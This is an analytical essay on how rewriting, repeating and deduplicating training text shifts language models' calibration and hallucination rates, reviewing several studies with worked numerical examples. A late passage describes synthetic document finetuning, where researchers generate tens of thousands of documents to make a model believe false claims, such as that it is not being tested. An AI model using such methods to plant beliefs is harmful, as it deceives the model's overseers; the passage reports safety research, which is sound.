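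Now suppose the developer rewrites every document four times and shuffles the 50,000 texts. The model still has 3,833 first encounters, but nearly all come early. In the last tenth of the pass, almost every text restates a fact the model has already seen, so the loss no longer penalizes a model that leaves no probability for unseen statements. This calculation shows only what the training loss rewards. Experiments are needed to measure how far a real network moves in that direction.

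### Reciting the rewritten corpus

The extreme case is a model that recites the augmented corpus. After targeted rewriting, it distributes its output like this:

| Statements | Total probability in the reciting model | Total probability in the source | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Facts originally seen once | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Facts originally seen twice | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
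| Facts originally seen three times or more | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Everything unseen | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Half the sum of the unrounded differences is 0.41. Uniform augmentation doesn't change the relative frequencies, so the reciting model's miscalibration stays at 0.22. The model doesn't hallucinate in either case.

The other calibration measure, $\delta$, is 0.22 under both policies, as it was before any rewriting. Targeted rewriting therefore looks harmful only by the first measure, under which the departure from the source nearly doubles.

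Miscalibration and $\delta$ differ because only miscalibration includes shifts of probability among facts the model has read. After targeted rewriting, the model gives each singleton 2.7 times its true probability and each common fact about half its true probability. These shifts don't affect $\delta$, which compares only the totals above a single threshold. As long as everything the model has read is above the threshold and everything else is below it, $\delta$ is the difference between the missing mass and the innovation rate.

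A model that doesn't recite shows why the difference matters. Suppose it keeps 0.22 for unseen statements, spread evenly, and divides the remaining 0.78 in the proportions of the targeted corpus:

| Model | Miscalibration | $\delta$ | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recites the original corpus | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Recites after uniform rewriting | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Recites after targeted rewriting | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0 |
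| Recites after rewriting of common facts only | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Keeps 0.22 for unseen statements, otherwise follows the targeted corpus | 0.25 | 0 | 0.22 |

For the last model, Corollary 1 gives a lower bound of 0.22 − 0.25, which is negative and so guarantees nothing. The version without prompts, by Kalai and colleagues, gives a lower bound of almost exactly 0.22. Used as a classifier, the model rejects the true facts it never read, which make up 22% of the true examples and therefore 11% of the test cases. The bound is twice that error, minus $\delta$ and a term of 0.0006 for the ratio of facts to falsehoods.

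So $\delta$ is the better guide to whether a model trained on rewritten text could have escaped the bound. Miscalibration is still worth measuring, because a model whose output is 59% facts that each come from a single page gives a strange picture of the world, even if every statement is true.

### Repeating examples in bigram models

Miao and Kearns tested the trade-off between calibration and hallucination in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (*PNAS*, February 2026). Their simpler experiments used 20,000 true statements about films from IMDb, each giving an actor, a costar, the film, its director, its genre and its year. They copied each statement a number of times according to a chosen probability distribution, then drew 5,000 statements from the resulting collection as training data. A bigram model then generated another 5,000 statements, and any that weren't among the 20,000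 true ones counted as hallucinations.

The first set of experiments varied how unevenly copies were distributed among the films. A Pareto distribution with a small shape parameter makes a few films very common, while a larger parameter makes the counts more equal, so more films appear exactly once in the sample. Hallucination rose with the singleton rate. A Zipf distribution, another standard model of long tails, gave the same pattern. Normal and Poisson distributions produced too narrow a range of singleton rates to be very useful.

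This sweep changes the source distribution, so the singleton rate and the missing mass change together. Paraphrasing doesn't change the missing mass, so the sweep doesn't show that paraphrasing reduces hallucination. The sweep also doesn't isolate the effect of the singleton rate, because even before the researchers intervened, miscalibration was lower where there were fewer singletons.

The second set of experiments is closer to what a developer does when repeating text. Miao and Kearns kept the source and the 5,000 training statements fixed and added an extra count for some statements. The singleton rate of the original sample therefore stayed the same, and only the model changed. Repeating 312 statements, about 6% of the sample, halved hallucination in some cases while miscalibration rose. Hallucination fell most when the sample contained many singletons.

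The result fits the bound, but bigram models also hallucinate for a reason unrelated to missing facts. Once the model has chosen "science fiction" as the genre, it no longer has access to the title, so it picks the year from all the science-fiction films in its training data. It can therefore attach one film's year to another film even if both statements were in that data. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to poor models, such as one that has access to only the previous two words and so can't determine whether "out of" should be followed by "his mind" or "her mind".

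Repeating a statement strengthens the links between its parts, so some of the improvement may come from fewer mix-ups of this kind. Miao and Kearns found that models with longer contexts generally hallucinated less, other things being equal, which suggests that mix-ups are a substantial part of all hallucinations. Their measurements don't separate mix-ups from guesses about films absent from the sample.

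*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), a near-replication, found a weaker effect. It used invented statements about which person ate which food at which place. Of 25,000 possible combinations, 2,000 were true, and the training set had 200 examples. Repeating some of these examples ten times reduced hallucination only modestly, and more repetition didn't always help. The setup differs from the original in several ways, including a much smaller training set and a larger share of possible statements that are true, so it's hard to say which difference matters.

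### Repeating examples in neural networks

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four transformer models on synthetic biographies. They generated 10,000 people with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer, and wrote each biography from sentence templates that came in four variants. They varied the Pareto parameter to make training sets with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. They measured hallucination when a model wrote biographies freely and, separately, how often it gave a wrong detail when prompted for one. One measure can rise while the other falls, because a model can answer questions well and still invent people.

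Without repetition, models trained on sets with fewer singletons learned faster and hallucinated less. To test repetition, the researchers repeated a random 5% to 30% of the examples, usually five or ten times, either at the start of training or in the last third.

The main result comes from T5-small, trained on a set with a singleton rate of 27.65%. When the researchers repeated 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage, hallucination fell by roughly 40%, but miscalibration rose and stayed high. Errors on prompted questions dipped slightly and then returned to about their previous level, whereas without the repetition they would have continued to fall slowly.

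The best time to repeat examples depended on the type of model:

| Models | Repetition in the first stage | Repetition in the last stage | Repetition in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small and T5-large | Little or no effect on hallucination | Less hallucination | Little or no effect |
| GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large | Less hallucination, by 8–10% | More hallucination | Little or no effect |

T5 has an encoder, which processes the input in both directions, and a decoder, which generates the output. GPT-2 has only a decoder, which processes text from left to right. Miao and Kearns suggest that this difference explains the reversal, but they didn't test that, and the two model families differ in other ways too. Most current large language models are decoders like GPT-2, so the relevant figure for them is probably the 8–10% reduction rather than the 40%, and repetition at the wrong time could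 do harm.

The GPT-2 results also weaken the claim that miscalibration reduces hallucination. Those models hallucinated more after repetition late in training, even though the repetition should have reduced hallucination under that claim if it made them less calibrated, as it did T5-small. The bound permits this because it is only a lower bound on hallucination.

According to Miao and Kearns, repetition makes a model overconfident about some facts, which moves probability away from the uncertain region where rare truths and plausible falsehoods look alike. In the small world's terms, the innovation rate falls. The explanation is plausible, but they report probabilities by confidence level, not the total probability each model assigned to statements outside its training data. Measuring the innovation rate directly would show whether the model stopped producing new statements or only became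 better at recalling its training data.

Based on their cost estimates, they recommend repeating 15% of the examples five times in the last stage. They also recommend data with a Pareto parameter of 1.5. With that data, hallucination fell by up to 38%, miscalibration rose by up to 17%, and training cost 1.5 times as much as the baseline. A developer can choose how often to repeat examples but has much less control over the Pareto parameter, which describes how often people write about each fact.

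None of these experiments targets singletons, which Miao and Kearns leave to future work, and none rewords the repeated examples. Paraphrasing would make the results harder to interpret, because varied wording also helps a model recall a fact. A fall in hallucination could then come from better recall, less innovation or both, and only one of these two causes involves calibration.

### The case against removing every duplicate

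Miao and Kearns argue that removing duplicates from training text isn't always beneficial, because adding the right duplicates at the right stage can reduce hallucination. They propose adding selected duplicates, typically after the main training, rather than leaving a web corpus as it is.

The distinction matters because duplicates on the web aren't a random sample. Most are copies of popular pages, so an uncleaned corpus would probably resemble the policy that repeats only common facts. The experiments don't compare cleaned and uncleaned corpora, so we can't tell from them whether ordinary deduplication increases hallucination.

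Miao and Kearns warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong. They compare this to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of an Anthropic model that constantly mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features. They also warn that too much repetition could make a model worse at tasks it should learn as rules, such as adding two numbers or counting the letters in a word. Their evidence from neural networks covers only structured biographies, so it may not carry over to other kinds of fact.

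### Miscalibration in the other direction

Corollary 1 subtracts miscalibration whatever its cause. If a model in the small world gives unseen statements a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.22 and otherwise keeps the source's proportions, its miscalibration is 0.18. The bound falls to 0.22 − 0.18 = 0.04, while the actual hallucination rate rises to 0.40.

Training with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single example can influence the model much, seems to have a similar effect. In their bigram experiment, Ramesh and colleagues added random noise to the count of every possible transition, including those that never occurred in the training data, and set negative counts to zero. Hallucination rose steadily with the amount of noise.

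They found an effect in the same direction in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. On recent AI topics, the average share of correct claims in its generated articles was 37.7% without privacy, 33.8% with moderate noise and 31.6% with more. With noise, the model also spread next-token probability over more candidates, whereas repetition usually concentrates it. Both can count as miscalibration, so a developer can't tell from a high miscalibration score alone whether to expect more hallucination or less.

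Neural networks respond to repetition even when everything is repeated equally, which should be harmless according to the frequencies alone. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained the open model gpt-oss-20b to propose materials, using data sets they built with different singleton rates. After one pass over the data in the last stage of training, the calibration error on the test set was about the same at every singleton rate, but after three or five passes it increased with the singleton rate.

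With one pass, the model found more new materials when the singleton rate was higher, but with three or five passes it found roughly the same number at every rate. The extra passes helped when there were few singletons and hurt when there were many. This fits the idea that repetition moves the model from predicting new facts toward reciting old ones. Repetition changes the task most in a data set full of singletons, because almost every example is new on the first pass and none is new on the second.

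The experiment repeats whole examples without rewording them. More passes also mean more training, so we can't attribute the entire effect to repetition. The experiment also counts singletons by chemical system (a set of elements), and one system can include several materials. Still, it is the closest available measurement to uniform augmentation, and it suggests that rewriting every document the same number of times can affect calibration even though relative frequencies stay the same.

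### Measuring calibration over meanings

To find out whether paraphrased training data has this effect, a developer needs a measure of calibration that doesn't depend on wording. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues provide one for questions in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They ask a model the same question 50 times and group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, and the model is right if that group matches the correct answer. The model is calibrated over meanings if its accuracy matches its confidence at every confidence level.

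They ran more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence. Many models further trained as assistants were not well calibrated and tended to be overconfident. Reasoning step by step also worsened calibration on mathematics, making base models underconfident. They usually gave the right answer more often than any other, but less often than their accuracy warranted.

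Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation that extends the loss argument from tokens to meanings. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. It could lower its loss by giving less probability to every wording of its most probable answer on those questions. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. Training should find such an adjustment if the model can predict, before it starts to answer, how likely it is to give each answer. That condition holds for simple factual questions but often fails when the model reaches its answer only after a long calculation.

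The theorem and the definition both refer to a stated distribution of questions and answers. The proof applies both to questions about the original documents and to questions about facts the model has read in five wordings, but calibration on one doesn't imply calibration on the other. Training on paraphrases still uses cross-entropy, so by this argument it should leave a model calibrated on text like its training text, but the argument doesn't cover new documents from the source. None of the reported comparisons varies how often the training text repeated a fact.

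Good calibration on this measure is also compatible with a lot of hallucination. When the memorizing algorithm from Theorem 2 guesses a birthday it hasn't read, its confidence and its accuracy are both about 0.3%, so it is calibrated although almost every such answer is wrong. (With only 50 samples its measured confidence would be too high. Two of 50 random dates usually coincide, so the largest group would typically contain 4% of the answers.)

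Low confidence on questions about unseen facts would therefore help a developer who rewrites training text, because it would distinguish the model's guesses from facts it has learned. It would be more worrying if the model were calibrated on facts from its corpus but also confident about everything else. To detect that, the developer has to test the model on facts missing from its corpus, which test sets made the usual way can leave out.

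### Splitting the data before paraphrasing

Developers normally set aside a random part of their data for testing and train on the rest. If they do this after paraphrasing, versions of the same document end up in both sets. In the small world with uniform rewriting, suppose the developer sets aside 5,000 of the 50,000 texts. A test text about a singleton states a fact absent from the training data only if the other four versions are also in the test set, which has a chance of about one in 10,000. We would therefore expect none of the 5,000 test texts to state a fact absent from the training data.

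| How the developer makes the test set | Test texts stating facts absent from training | Measured $\delta$ of a reciting model |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenth of the texts, after uniform rewriting | 0.002% | 0 |
| Random tenth of the texts, after targeted rewriting | 1.2% | 0.01 |
| Random tenth of the original documents, before any rewriting | 24% | 0.24 |

With the first kind of test set, the reciting model looks calibrated. With the second, almost all of the few unread facts are ones with two original documents, which the developer didn't rewrite. Only the third kind shows how much of the source the training documents miss. It gives 24% instead of 22% because the model now trains on 9,000 original documents, and a smaller sample misses slightly more.

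The wrong split can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Suppose one model recites the uniformly rewritten corpus, and a second follows the same frequencies but reserves 0.22 of its probability for unseen statements. On a test set of rewrites, the second model's loss is higher by $\log_2(1/0.78)$, about 0.36 bits per document, because it has kept probability for facts that never come up. A developer who compares these losses would prefer the reciting model, but its loss is infinite on documents set aside before rewriting. Kalai and colleagues exclude such a model from their account of well-trained base models because it fails to approximate the source, but this failure doesn't show up on a test set of rewrites.

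The developer should therefore set aside original documents first, count singletons in the rest, and only then rewrite it. The rewriting model shouldn't have access to the held-out documents, and copies of one page on different sites should stay on the same side of the split.

The test set should also contain only original documents. If the developer applied targeted rewriting before a split by source and then tested on all versions of each held-out document, about 60% of the test texts would state facts absent from training. The developer would greatly overestimate the missing mass because each singleton would count five times.

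For their materials task, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained on a database as it stood in November 2024 and tested on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. Splitting by date keeps test examples out of the training data and suits a study of discovery. But every test formula is new by construction, so the share of unseen facts in the test set doesn't measure the missing mass. To study the original distribution, they also held out examples from the 2024 version. On those, the model produced more discoveries and more hallucinations as the singleton rate of its training data rose, as we would expect if both come from the probability the model assigns to things absent from that data.

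## Answers about facts the model never saw

When a model writes freely, it can avoid facts it never read by writing only about those it has read. Repetition seems to encourage this, which may be why Miao and Kearns's biography-writing models sometimes hallucinated less after repetition. But the model can't choose the subject when a user asks it a question. Suppose someone asks a model from the small world for the birthday of a person who appears in none of its 10,000 documents. The model can guess a date, answer "I don't know", or give someone else's birthday.

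We can't predict from a model's free writing whether it will abstain or invent an answer when asked about a person it never read about. To get the reciting model's answer to a question, we would divide the probability it gives each statement about the person by the total for all such statements. For an unseen person, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A real network always produces some response, which depends on how it generalizes from the people it has read about. Two networks could both be free of hallucination in their own writing, while one abstains on every question about an unseen person and the other always invents a date.

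### Fewer examples of "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues treat the abstention rate as fixed in advance, so the memorizing algorithm behind Theorem 2 doesn't have to learn it. A trained model has to learn the rate from its training text, and rewriting that text can change how often abstentions appear in it.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 training examples about birthdays, of which 8,000 give the right date and 2,000 contain "I don't know" instead. The source of these examples abstains 20% of the time on every question. A quarter of users' questions are about people whose birthdays never appear in the examples. Assume the model recalls every date it was trained on and abstains on every question at the rate in its training set, whether or not it has seen the answer. The table compares three versions of the training set, ignoring the small correction terms in the bound.

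| Training set | Share of abstentions | Right answers | Wrong answers | $\delta$ | Lower bound on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0 | 20% |
| Four rewrites of each answer added | 4.8% | 71% | 24% | 0.04 | 16% |
| Four rewrites of each "I don't know" added | 56% | 33% | 11% | 0.09 | 11% |

Rewriting only the answers leaves 2,000 abstentions among 42,000 examples, so the model guesses more often about people missing from its training text. Its errors rise by 4 points while the lower bound falls by 4. The developer might not notice, because correct answers rise by 11 points. Rewriting only the abstentions cuts errors almost in half, but the model also declines to give many dates it would otherwise get right.

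This calculation is an inference from the definitions in Theorem 2, and Kalai and colleagues don't discuss rewriting. The effect would be tiny in ordinary web text, where abstentions are rare. If abstentions make up 1% of the examples, rewriting every answer four times lowers their share to 0.2%, and the model guesses on fewer than one extra question in a hundred. The risk is greater in question-and-answer sets made for fine-tuning. The calculation's weakest assumption is that a model abstains at the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

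### False confidence about new people

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tested what a network predicts about people absent from its training data. They trained a small transformer (44 million parameters, excluding word embeddings) on biographies of 64,000 invented people and, during training, measured its predictions for 16,000 other invented people.

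A model that knows nothing about a person does best by predicting each detail according to how common it is in the population. If birth months are equally common, it should give each a probability of 1/12, for a baseline average loss of log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. If it instead puts 70% on one month and spreads the rest evenly, its average loss rises to 4.8 bits. A loss above the baseline on unseen people is therefore a sign of false confidence.

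At first the network learned only how common each detail was, and its loss stayed at the baseline. When it began to learn about individuals, its loss on the unseen people almost immediately rose above the baseline, because it had started to make confident, wrong predictions about them. But it was still less confident about them than about the people in its training data, so Zucchet and colleagues conclude that hallucinations can be detected to some extent. Gradually increasing the number of people in the training data made little difference to these measurements.

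False confidence doesn't make a model's guesses less accurate. If birth months are unrelated to names, a guess about an unseen person's birth month is right one time in twelve, whether the model gives it a probability of 8% or 70%. But a confident guess looks more like a remembered fact, so it can be harder to tell from the probability that the model is guessing.

The training text in this experiment resembles a heavily paraphrased corpus, since no biography appeared twice and all the text about a person drew on one record. Zucchet and colleagues didn't report the confidence test for less varied text, so we don't know how much of the false confidence comes from the variety. Varied text helps a network learn about individuals, so it might also make false confidence appear sooner.

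The wrong details may belong to people with similar names. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, describe recall with a simple model of memory. Each name $x$ has a vector $k_x$, each answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$, and $f(x')$ is the stored answer for a stored name $x'$. The score of answer $y$ for name $x$ is

$$s_y(x) = \sum_{x'} (u_y\cdot u_{f(x')})\,(k_{x'}\cdot k_x),$$

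summed over all stored names. For a stored name, the largest contribution normally comes from its own entry. An unseen name has no entry, so the highest score tends to go to an answer stored under similar names.

Kaplan and colleagues use this model to explain how new facts damage old ones. Extending it to unseen names is an inference. If that inference holds, repetition could strengthen the borrowed answers along with the stored ones. The effect would be limited, because repeating a fact changes the network less and less once the network predicts it well.

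### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Whether a model guesses or abstains also depends on its later training. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on questions about people, places and works. To find out which facts the model already knew, they collected 170 of its answers to each question and classified a fact as unknown if none was right. This tests recall, so some of the unknown facts may well have been in the training text.

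The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If the researchers stopped training early, the unknown examples did almost no harm. As the model learned them, it got more of the other test questions wrong, including questions it could answer before. The fine-tuned models correctly answered at most 3.2% of test questions about unknown facts.

Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". In both versions, half the training examples concerned unknown facts. The paper reports accuracy only on the questions the model didn't answer with "I don't know", but we can work out the results as shares of all test questions.

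| Label on the unknown examples | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| The correct answer | Continued to the end | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | Continued to the end | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The new labels cut wrong answers by more than half, but lowered right answers by 4 to 7 points. They also stopped longer training from making the remaining answers less accurate.

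Kang and colleagues (2024) offer a reason for this, which Gekhman and colleagues summarize. A fine-tuned model's response to an unfamiliar question resembles the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning. If so, the overall share of abstentions matters less than the calculation above assumes. Adding rewrites of answers the model already knows would do little harm. The danger would come from examples that answer questions still unfamiliar to the model.

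Gekhman and colleagues thought that the model was probably learning to give answers with no basis in what it knew, because the damage to known facts extended to kinds of question that weren't in the fine-tuning data. Later work by Kaplan and colleagues suggests instead that the damage depends on how closely the new names resemble real ones. They first reproduced the damage in newer models. The accuracy of Qwen 2.5 1.5B on facts it had known fell by about 15 points from a peak of 93%. They then taught it 10,000 invented facts about which country a place is in. Accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points when the invented names resembled real ones, like "Bergadena", and by only 2.1 points when they were random identifiers. With a million invented facts, it fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the random identifiers.

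The form of the names shouldn't matter so much if the cause were simply a habit of answering. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. They cut the 15-point loss to about 2 points by penalizing the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier version of itself, and it still learned the new facts. But they tested only questions the model could answer before, so a habit of answering could still explain how it responds to questions about facts it never saw.

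A developer who adds paraphrases late in training should therefore care whether the facts are new to the model. Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning on new people quickly destroyed much of what their network knew about people from its earlier training. Mixing in the old biographies helped only partly. In another run, they fine-tuned a network on 120,000 people who had appeared only rarely in its earlier training. Its accuracy on them rose from about 50% to nearly 70%, without the same rapid loss of other knowledge.

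### Invented festivals and diseases

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested larger models on more than 60,000 concepts that don't exist. They recombined parts of real names into new ones, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", and discarded any that appeared in Dolma, an open corpus of more than two trillion tokens. They asked 21 models whether the concepts exist, what they mean, and when and where they originated. Another model judged whether each response abstained, and any that didn't counted as a hallucination because there is nothing true to report about a made-up concept.

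On a subset of about a thousand invented terms, the hallucination rate depended heavily on the question:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | Where did it originate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 4% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 16% |

When asked whether a nonexistent term existed, GPT-OSS nearly always recognized that it didn't. When the question presupposed that the term existed, the model usually gave a place of origin. So it had some information about the limits of its knowledge but often failed to use it. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and current systems may do better. Jung and Gonen also noticed that web search often helps commercial chatbots abstain, probably because the search finds nothing.

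Extra training on a subject gave mixed results. A medical version of Gemma 3 4B hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general version. But a medical version of Mistral 7B did worse than the original (76% against 67%), and so did a legal version on questions about invented legal terms (90% against 64%). These comparisons don't isolate the effect of repetition, but they give developers no reason to assume that training a model on more medical text will teach it to recognize which diseases were missing from its training data.

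A model can abstain from answering a question and still say something false about a related concept. Jung and Gonen found this in 17% of the 64 abstentions they checked.

An invented festival differs from a real person whom the model never read about, because the person has a birthday and it would be wrong to deny that they exist. But a model without web search may be unable to distinguish the two cases. Jung and Gonen also tested real concepts that appear at most 15 times in Dolma. Across eight models and several kinds of question, abstention rates for these rare concepts correlated at 0.755 with the rates for invented ones, compared with only 0.322 for concepts that appear at least 500 times. The models therefore seem to treat concepts they may have read about a few times somewhat like concepts they never read about. This doesn't show that they can't distinguish the two, since the rates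 could rise and fall together and still differ in level.

Models can also attach a fact to the wrong person even when they know the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fit two similar scientists until a final detail ruled one out. Eight configurations of commercial and open models picked the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37% of cases when given only the two names to choose from. The models made many of these errors even though they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

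Hu and colleagues argue that the more frequent association wins. For example, a model may choose Einstein for a physicist who "did not formulate" special relativity, because texts so often connect him with that theory. In their analysis, the odds of the wrong answer grow with the ratio

$$\frac{\pi(\text{misleading association})}{\pi(\text{correct association})},$$

where $\pi$ is the frequency in pretraining. Targeted rewriting changes such ratios. If the misleading association came from one page and the correct one from two, four rewrites of the first page would raise the ratio from 0.5 to 2.5. However, the derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the result. The experiment also didn't vary how often the models had read each fact. It therefore gives us a reason to worry about targeted rewriting,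 but no measurement of its effect.

### What post-training can recover

Training a model to abstain doesn't give it the missing facts, but it can prevent errors about them. In the birthday example, suppose post-training leaves the model's responses about known birthdays unchanged and makes it abstain on all the others. The model would then make no errors. This is consistent with the bound because $\delta$ would be 0.20, the full missing mass.

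Developers often have a reason not to train models this way. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". Under such scoring, guessing a birthday at random is better than abstaining, because the guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. They propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, so guessing a birthday at random loses 0.99 points on average.

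This scoring encourages abstention only if the model can detect when it is guessing. If a model has 70% confidence in an invented birth month, that confidence implies an average gain of 0.4 points from answering. If such guesses are right one time in twelve, answering loses an average of 0.83 points. Post-training therefore needs some signal that separates the facts a model has learned from those it has not.

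Several results suggest that such signals exist. The model in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment made less confident predictions about people it hadn't seen, and questions about existence revealed knowledge that other questions didn't. Kalai and colleagues also cite earlier work finding that a model's internal activations help predict whether its answers are accurate. Repeated sampling works too, though generating 170 answers per question takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues compared it with asking the model how likely the correct answer is to be true. When both methods classified the same share of questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model later correctly answered many more of the questions that the second method had classified as unknown, so that method had misclassified more of them.

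But these signals reflect confidence, accuracy or recall, not what the model has read. A fact that the model read once and stored badly can look the same as one it never read. A plausible invented name can also have a vector similar to those of real names. Kaplan and colleagues compared the vectors for invented places with those for real cities before any fine-tuning. The average similarity was 0.71 for names built from parts of real ones and 0.45 for random identifiers.

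Heavy paraphrasing could make it easier or harder to separate facts the model has read from facts it hasn't. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, varied biographies led the network to attach a person's details to the name, so a known name should produce a much stronger response than it would without paraphrasing. Fewer facts in the corpus would then be poorly stored, and a model trained to abstain would lose fewer right answers. But when a network trains on many rewrites, new facts rarely appear late in training, so the training loss does little to discourage false confidence about new names. Confidence could rise for both read and unread facts, and post-training would benefit only if it rose more for the facts the model had read.

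None of these experiments trains one model on original documents and another on paraphrases of them, then measures both models' confidence on seen and unseen facts. A developer could run that test by setting some documents aside before paraphrasing. The result would depend on how much the confidence scores for seen and unseen facts overlap.

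## When the only source is wrong

A model that can tell what it has read from what it hasn't may still confidently give false answers, because the text it read may be wrong. The theorems assume that the training documents contain no errors. Without that assumption, even a model that only recites its training text can hallucinate. There is also a second uncertainty about singletons, because no other document supports or contradicts them.

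Suppose 5% of the 10,000 documents in the small world each contain a different mistake. About 2,704 statements then appear exactly once: 2,204 true facts and 500 errors. Errors therefore make up 18% of the singletons. If the developer rewrites every singleton document four times, false texts grow from 5% of the corpus to 12%, and a model that recites the enlarged corpus makes false statements 12% of the time. Rewriting every document equally often would leave the share at 5%. Targeted rewriting does more harm because all the errors are singletons, while most of the true documents are not.

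### Five pages and five rewrites

Suppose a web page says that a small company went bankrupt. Before reading it, we give this a probability of 10%. Pages on such questions are right 80% of the time, so a page reports a bankruptcy with probability 0.8 if it happened and 0.2 if it didn't. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds after reading} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{texts}\mid\text{bankrupt})}{P(\text{texts}\mid\text{not bankrupt})}.$$

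The odds start at 1 to 9. One page multiplies them by 4, which gives 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. Five independent pages that agree multiply them by $4^5 = 1{,}024$, which gives a probability of 99.1%.

Now suppose a language model produces five rewrites, $r_1,\dots,r_5$, of a single page $x$. It works only from the page, so the probability of each rewrite given the page is the same whether or not the company went bankrupt. These factors cancel:

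$$\frac{P(x\mid\text{bankrupt})\,\prod_i P(r_i\mid x)}{P(x\mid\text{not bankrupt})\,\prod_i P(r_i\mid x)} \;=\; \frac{0.8}{0.2} \;=\; 4.$$

The justified confidence is still 31%, and it would be the same after five thousand rewrites. Anyone who mistakes the rewrites for independent reports will be 99% sure of a claim that is probably false.

| Texts reporting the bankruptcy | Odds multiplied by | Justified confidence |
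|---|---|---|
| One page | 4 | 31% |
| Five independent pages | 1,024 | 99.1% |
| Five rewrites of one page | 4 | 31% |
| Five texts, with a 10% chance that all come from one page | 18 | 67% |

The last row is for a reader who doesn't know where the texts came from. Even a small chance that they share an origin removes much of the benefit of their agreement, so a developer who has lost the document identifiers loses much of that benefit as well as the singleton count.

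The contrast is sharper for birthdays, because two independent mistakes rarely produce the same date. If pages are right 80% of the time and wrong dates are spread evenly, two independent pages that agree justify 99.98% confidence, while two versions of one page justify only 80%, the same as a single page.

### Training models on false claims

Safety researchers sometimes train a model to accept a false claim, for example to see how it behaves when it wrongly thinks that nobody is testing it. One method, synthetic document finetuning, is close to a developer rewriting a wrong page thousands of times. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) started *Believe It or Not* with one description of a world in which the claim is true, several paragraphs long. A language model turned it into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers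 mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the result.

They did this for 24 false claims, from plausible recent events to an inverse-cube law of gravity. They measured belief as the share of answers that another model judged to fit the false claim better than the truth. Belief typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. The models then applied the false claims in programming tasks and rough estimates, and usually maintained them through four rounds of argument with another model. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile.

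Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that models may learn more from documents that look trustworthy. To test this, Slocum's team revised the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none. These changes made no clear difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic.

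The rewriting hid the documents' common origin, and a person who read 40,000 articles by apparently different authors would probably accept the claim too. The result therefore doesn't prove that the model weighs evidence badly. Better evidence comes from the same study's test of training on 40,000 plain paraphrases of the description instead of varied documents. The model did about as well on direct questions, although it applied the claim less in other contexts. But Slocum and colleagues didn't train a model on independent reports of the same claim, so we can't tell how much more those would have influenced it.

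The models did respond to something like the prior in Bayes' rule. The probability the original model gave a false claim predicted fairly well how strongly the trained model would believe it, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures. This offers little protection against a wrong birthday for an obscure person, since nothing else in the corpus makes one date less plausible than another. Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned invented biographies by training many times on five versions of each, and they would presumably have learned a real person's wrong birthday just as well.

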